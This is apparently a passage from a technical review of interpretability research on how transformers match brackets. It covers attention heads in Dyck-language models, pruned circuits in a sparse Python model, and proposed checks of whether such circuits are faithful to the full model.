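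Pythia-1B also looks up openers, though less sharply than the small models. The layer 14 head in the third stage gives the matching opener 18% of its attention on average, compared with about 98% in the Dyck models. Ji and colleagues replaced the key at that opener with the key of a different type of opener at the same position in another string, and the attention fell to 6%. This shows that the head responds to the key's content, not only its position. Because the replacement bracket could differ in both type and depth, the experiment can't determine which of the two the head uses to find a match.

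The computation is also spread over many parts of the model. Partway through training, removing all eight heads of layer 0 lowered the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80 (measured as a difference in output scores). Removing them one at a time produced drops that added up to only 0.08, so each head was nearly dispensable while the other seven remained. By the end of training, the joint drop was 1.56 and the separate drops added up to 1.33. Some parts of the circuit reduce accuracy. Removing the contribution of any one of the last three MLPs to the choice of closing bracket raised accuracy by more than two points, which resembles the interference that Rai and colleagues describe.

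A smaller language model shows a similar mixture of lookup and distributed work. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 simple pieces. They looked for the pieces the model needs to close the angle bracket in `< u , v`. A set of 14 pieces gave the right answer, but it failed when the researchers ablated the other pieces in the most damaging combination, so the full computation uses more than these 14. In layer 2, a query for closing brackets and similar marks matches a key for opening ones. Removing two pieces of the later MLPs lowered the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.046 and raised the probability of other closers such as `)`, so these pieces help select the bracket type. The prompt has only one open bracket, so the model could solve it without measuring depth.

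### Signs of averaging in the early layers

The long-list attack works on dense models, which is consistent with averaging, but this evidence is only behavioural. Neither Rai and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues report testing whether any head attends uniformly. Ji and colleagues do describe the layer 0 heads as mixing token features across the preceding text, and two of their measurements are relevant to whether this mixing supplies nesting depth.

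On strings with two bracket types, a linear probe at layer 2 could explain 86% of the variance in depth before training, when the model's weights were random. This is probably because untrained heads average over the tokens they can see. Random initial weights usually give those tokens similar attention scores, so each head computes something close to a uniform average, from which a probe can estimate depth. The distance to the latest unclosed opener depends on the order of the brackets, which a uniform average discards. The probe explained only 3% of the variance in that distance before training and 68% afterwards. Ji and colleagues don't give this explanation, but measuring the attention weights at the first checkpoint would test it. If it is right, a model has a rough depth signal before it learns anything, and finding that signal in a trained model is weak evidence about what the model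 has learned.

The other measurement suggests that the trained model hardly needs depth from layer 0 to choose between closers. Ji and colleagues replaced the output of each layer 0 head with its average at the same position over many strings. This removes information about the particular string but keeps what position alone predicts. The model's preference for the right closer over a wrong one fell by only 3.9% on Dyck strings and by 12.8% on natural text. However, comparing two closers doesn't test whether the model detects that a bracket is still open, and depth would be more useful for that. The heads in layers 1 and 2 that help update the stack could also do averaging.

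*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a small language model with the arrangement closest to the two-layer Dyck models. Three of its heads specialise in nested pairs, such as brackets and quotation marks. The two in layer 1 attend mainly to the matching opener, while the one in layer 0 attends more broadly. Broad attention isn't necessarily uniform, though, and the pattern doesn't establish that the layer 0 head supplies depth to the other two.

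## Are the circuits found the ones the models use?

Attention patterns, simplified copies of a model and pruned circuits can suggest an algorithm that the full model doesn't use. The best evidence that models do use the bracket circuits comes from intervening on the full model or correctly predicting its errors. The Python circuit has passed some tests of this kind, but nobody has reported the most direct test of its averaging head.

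### One attention pattern, several algorithms

In several Dyck models, the second-layer head attends sharply to the top of the stack. Wen and colleagues prove that a second-layer head with uniform attention can also match brackets of several types. Their theorem covers two-layer models with a *minimal first layer*, whose output at each token depends only on the token's bracket type and depth.

Such a head can have a value channel for every combination of bracket type and depth. Each opener adds 1 to its channel, and its closer subtracts 1 from the same channel. After `([{}`, the curly pair has cancelled. With a start token in front, the head averages over five tokens, which gives 1/5 in the channel for "round, depth 1", 1/5 in the channel for "square, depth 2" and 0 in all the others. The current depth is 2, so an MLP can look up the type stored for that depth and predict `]`. The C-RASP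 programs for Dyck languages with a depth limit use the same counters.

The general requirement is that every closed pair must cancel. Let s(q, x) be the score that a closer q gives to token x, and let v(x) be the value vector of x after subtracting the mean of its coordinates. For every matching pair, the *balance condition* is

exp(s(q, opener)) × v(opener) + exp(s(q, closer)) × v(closer) = 0

s(q, opener) − s(q, closer) must therefore be the same for every q. Uniform attention meets this requirement because the difference is always zero. Uneven attention can meet it too, but if openers get twice the weight of closers, the closers' values have to be twice as large as the openers'.

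The proof that balance is necessary adds closed pairs to a string. If each pair left a remainder r, 1,000 copies of the pair would add 1,000r to the sum. Layer normalisation would then scale down the whole sum, including the contribution of the open brackets. With enough pairs, the model could no longer detect the type of the last open bracket, so it would fail on some long string. Conversely, balance is sufficient for perfect prediction at any length, given suitable first-layer codes and a large enough MLP.

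The theorem's main assumption, that the first layer passes on only type and depth, excludes stack-like heads. Under this assumption, two openers with the same type and depth have identical keys, so the second layer can't attend more to the later one. The sharp heads in other Dyck models use position. The theorem therefore doesn't show which method an ordinary model will learn. Wen and colleagues also ran experiments on this question.

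Researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 brackets. On similar strings, every model chose at least 97% of closers correctly. The researchers then compared the second-layer attention of 40 training runs on one string of 16 brackets by summing the squared differences between attention weights. The average difference between two runs was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. So models that agreed on nearly every answer differed in their attention almost as much as random patterns do. Most of the models' patterns were not stack-like, and models with attention fixed at uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

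Balance better predicted behaviour on long strings. Among models with a minimal first layer, those that violated balance more did worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for any change in their predictions when a closed block such as `(())` was added before the string. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

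These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect attention to the stack top that Sharma and colleagues found. The difference in languages may explain this, though nobody has tested it. A uniform head has to distinguish 8 combinations of type and depth in Dyck-(2, 4) but 200 in Dyck-(20, 10), and the models in both studies had at most 64 channels. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depended on attention to the stack top. When they masked that connection, accuracy fell to chance.

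A uniform attention pattern is even weaker evidence of what a head computes than a sharp one, because the head can use it to compute the share of openers, the signed depth average or a code for the whole stack. The case that the Python circuit counts therefore depends on what head 125 averages and which later parts use the result.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar brackets

Researchers often study a head by reducing its queries and keys to a few dimensions that they can plot. Friedman and colleagues tested whether such a reduced model still behaves like the original on new kinds of string. They trained two-layer models on 200,000 Dyck-(20, 10) strings and simplified the second-layer head in three ways:

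- They projected its queries and keys onto the few directions along which these vary most.
- They replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- They moved all attention to the highest-scoring token, which makes it *one-hot*.

They fitted the projections and clusters to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no data. The test sets contained 20,000 strings each, and accuracy refers to closers at least 10 positions after their opener:

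| Test strings | What is new | Original model's accuracy | Projected or clustered version | One-hot version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the bracket types | 100% | Close match | Close match |
| Unseen structures, up to 32 brackets | The order of openers and closers | Nearly 100% | Worse match | Close match |
| Unseen structures, over 32 brackets | The order, and often the length | Nearly 100% | Worse match | Close match |
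| Unseen depth | Nesting beyond the training limit | About 75% | Worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

With eight dimensions, the projected model failed on some strings of depth 11 and 12 that the original got right. The model with one-hot attention did better than the original at greater depths. There, the original often gave the right token the most attention but also gave too much to other tokens, and one-hot attention removed that error. A simplified model can therefore seem faithful to the original on familiar strings but perform better or worse than it on others.

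Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in code. They trained four-layer models on Java functions nested at most three deep, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for whitespace and keywords. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, possibly because the surrounding code often reveals which bracket comes next.

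These results don't refute the depth-matching account of the Dyck models, since the plotted directions did show depth and position. The Python circuit is also a simplified model, fitted to examples of one task, so it needs the same test on inputs that differ from those examples. The errors on long lists partly support the circuit, because it correctly predicted which way the full model would err.

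### Can pruning produce a circuit that wasn't there?

In 2026, a researcher repeated the sparse training and pruning on simple English stories, using tasks that involved no brackets. The models had to choose "he" or "she" after a name, choose "him" or "her" in a sentence about two people, and decide whether a sentence ended in a full stop or a question mark. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, so the main result of Gao and colleagues held up. But several of the circuits did not match the computation in the full model.

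In the most striking test, the researcher turned the pronoun task into nonsense by making the right answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the full model to give these answers, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave them with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

The model presumably had information about the names' gender, so pruning only had to connect it to the wrong words. It could do so by deleting whatever normally outweighed a weak, accidental connection. There are many ways to do this. For example, a model with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30 nodes.

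Wen and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. For any transformer whose weight matrices are not too large, a wider random transformer with four times as many layers can, with high probability, be made to approximate it closely just by setting some of the random weights to zero. The pruned network's function would then come entirely from the choice of weights to delete. Gao and colleagues delete whole nodes instead of single weights. This gives their method far less freedom, but the nonsense task shows that it still had enough.

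The English circuits had other faults. One node responded to male names in the full model, but after pruning it responded to female names, with the opposite sign. Another separated questions from statements only in the pruned model.

Pruning could also keep a shortcut and discard the method that generalises. The "him" or "her" prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so the gender of either name was enough to find the answer. The full model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the wrong name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of their circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when both people had the same gender.

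The bracket circuit may likewise have lost a part that subtracts closing brackets, if nested lists in the examples always have a higher share of opening brackets than flat ones.

Normalisation can make the problem worse. A pruned model has less in its residual stream, so the final normalisation magnifies what remains. A signal too weak to affect the full model's answer can decide the pruned model's answer. Fixing the normalisation at the full model's scale produced much larger circuits at the same loss. This improved generalisation in one model but reduced it in another, so it isn't a complete solution.

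The replication replaced activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. The researcher later suggested that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. The exact results may therefore not carry over to the Python model, although both methods use the resulting loss to choose which nodes to remove.

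### Is head 125 uniform in the full model?

In one of the pruned pronoun circuits, a head attended evenly to all tokens, although in the full model it attended sharply to the name. This directly calls the Python circuit into question, because that circuit depends on a head that attends evenly.

The published description of head 125 doesn't rule out the same artefact. Pruning replaces each key channel it removes with the channel's average, which is the same at every position. If it removes all of a head's key channels, the head's keys become constant and its attention becomes uniform, whatever it was before. Gao and colleagues describe head 125 as having constant keys and queries close to zero, which would be true whether its attention was already uniform in the full model or pruning made it uniform.

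They did test a similar simplification in their string-closing circuit. They fixed a query at a constant value and measured the full model's loss on all kinds of training data. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. They don't report such a test for head 125.

The errors on long lists provide indirect evidence, because they occurred in the unpruned model and followed the activation of channel 1249, where head 125 writes. If the head attended to openers very sharply, adding elements to the list would hardly weaken its output. The following figures show how the weakening depends on the head's preference for openers. They assume two openers and compare a text of 13 tokens with one of 143, the lengths used earlier for lists of 5 and 70 elements:

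| Score advantage of openers | Attention on openers, 13 tokens | Attention on openers, 143 tokens | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.15 | 0.014 | 11-fold |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 6-fold |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 3.5-fold |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 1.4-fold |

The activation in the published plot seems to fall by less than a factor of four. A head with uniform attention would fit this drop if enough other code came before the list. A head that favoured openers by about three points would fit it with no other code before the list. Dilution in the full model therefore makes very sharp attention unlikely, but it doesn't show that attention is uniform.

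The evidence also doesn't show that head 125 alone is responsible, since layer 3 also writes to channel 1249. It resolves the concern that pruning created a length-dependent signal, but it doesn't establish how head 125 attends in the unpruned model. Anyone with the released weights could measure that.

### What averages leave out

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, the method Redwood Research applied to its bracket classifier. Causal scrubbing fills the parts outside a circuit with values from random inputs, which is a harder test than filling them with averages.

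Suppose the Python model has a channel outside the circuit that lowers the nesting signal whenever the text contains closers. Replacing the channel's value with its average lowers the signal by the same amount on every input, which a shift in the threshold can offset. Replacing it with values from random pieces of code would lower the signal a lot on some inputs and hardly at all on others. Some answers would then change, showing that the circuit had left out something the model uses. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the test with random values much harder to pass than their own, which uses averages.

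They defend averages by arguing that unnatural activations should harm a circuit much more often than they help it. This is reasonable for ablations chosen at random, but pruning selects the ablations that help. The nonsense circuit shows how misleading the result can be.

As their other safeguard, they removed the circuit from the full model, and performance collapsed. The nonsense circuit could not pass this test, because the full model did not have that circuit's ability. A circuit that passes may still be incomplete, or may consist of parts that many tasks need. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks consist of such shared parts.

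Causal scrubbing also swaps values that an explanation treats as equivalent. This matters for the Python circuit because the size of channel 1249's value carries information, and Gao and colleagues note that explaining such a feature means accounting for how strongly it is active as well as when. If the channel represents depth, its value on one list of depth 2 should work for any other list of depth 2. By the token counts used earlier, the share of openers is 0.25 for a list with two rows of two items, 0.13 for a list with two rows of five, and 0.17 for a short flat list. Because the list with long rows has a lower share than the flat list, copying its channel value into the model while it processes the short rows should change the model's answer from `]]` to `]`.

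Such a change would support the claim that the channel measures the share of openers, and would show that it does not represent depth. A study can identify the right parts of a circuit but misdescribe what they compute.

### Different circuits for different templates

A circuit may also be faithful for one way of writing the task but not for another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tested this on the sparse and dense models that Gao and colleagues released. Its two tasks were closing a string with the right quotation mark and predicting what follows `else` or `elif`. It didn't include bracket counting.

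Each task came in many templates. The string, for example, could be in a print statement, a function call or a nested loop. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues scored the connections in the model and kept about 5.2% of them as the circuit. They compared circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The averages for prompts from different templates were:

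| Model | Closing a string | `else` or `elif` |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Dense, similar loss to the 3.7 million model | 0.37 | 0.39 |

An index of 0.31 means that two circuits of equal size share just under half of their connections. Two random selections of this size would have an index of about 0.03, so the circuits for different templates are partly the same. Among the sparse models, those with the fewest nonzero weights had the most overlap between templates, but their circuits for different tasks also overlapped more. Wu and colleagues therefore can't tell whether sparsity merges the circuits for one task or makes unrelated circuits share more parts.

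The fixed size of the circuits may exaggerate the differences between them. A circuit with 5.2% of the connections probably includes many that hardly matter, and these could vary from prompt to prompt while a small core stayed the same. But differences between circuits can affect the output. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues applied a circuit found on one sentence to another that needed a plural verb. The full model favoured plural verbs by 12 percentage points, while the transferred circuit favoured singular verbs by 22.

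The measured overlap also depends on how researchers compare circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to write steps of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring heads of a dense and a sparse model was high when they used a fixed rule to break ties in score, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to a random baseline.

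The Python circuit relies on a uniform average, which ignores where the brackets are, so `x = [[1, 2` and `return [[1, 2` should both depend on head 125. If ablating the head prevented the model from closing nested lists in assignments but not in return statements, the published circuit would be only one of several that the model uses. Gao and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Proving that a circuit works

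Researchers have also proposed verifying circuits formally, with a proof that covers every input of a certain kind instead of a sample. Redwood's proof that leaking attention can't hide an error in a string whose total is zero is a small example.

A proof for the Python circuit could begin with how even head 125's attention has to be. If no two of its scores differ by more than ε, each of the n visible tokens has a weight between exp(−ε)/n and exp(ε)/n. The head's output then lies between exp(−ε) and exp(ε) times the share of openers. For a flat list with a share of 1/6 and a nested one with a share of 1/4, a single threshold is certain to work if

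exp(ε) / 6 < exp(−ε) / 4

which holds for ε up to about 0.20. Measuring the scores on a few inputs would only show that the condition holds for those inputs. A proof would need a bound on the scores for every allowed list. It would also have to bound the influence of everything outside the circuit, including the 1,217 connections that the description omits. Sparse weights should make this easier, because each channel has few inputs to consider.

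### Checks for a bracket circuit

A faithful circuit has to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, since many different circuits can give the right answers on easy lists. It must also work when the rest of the model behaves normally. These checks would test both requirements on the Python circuit:

| Check | How to apply it | Evidence against the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the full model | Measure head 125's weights on unpruned runs | Some tokens get much more weight than others |
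| Random values outside the circuit | Give omitted nodes their values from unrelated code | Answers change on ordinary lists |
| Interchange | Swap channel 1249 between lists with the same share of openers but different depths | Answers change |
| Removal | Ablate the circuit in the full model | The model still closes lists correctly, or unrelated tasks suffer just as much |
| Agreement on new inputs | Compare the circuit with the full model on long rows, after closed lists and in other templates | The two give different answers |
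| Nonsense control | Prune for `if` after flat lists and `def` after nested ones | The circuit is about as small as the real one |
| Repeated pruning | Use many random starts, with and without fixed normalisation | The circuits behave differently on new inputs |

The interchange check assumes that the channel measures the share of openers. To test whether the channel measures depth, researchers would swap values between lists with the same depth but different shares.

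Researchers should also report how they extracted the circuit and, if they compare it with others, how they handled ties and how much overlap they would expect by chance. Sheng and Fu found that such choices can determine whether two models appear to share a circuit.
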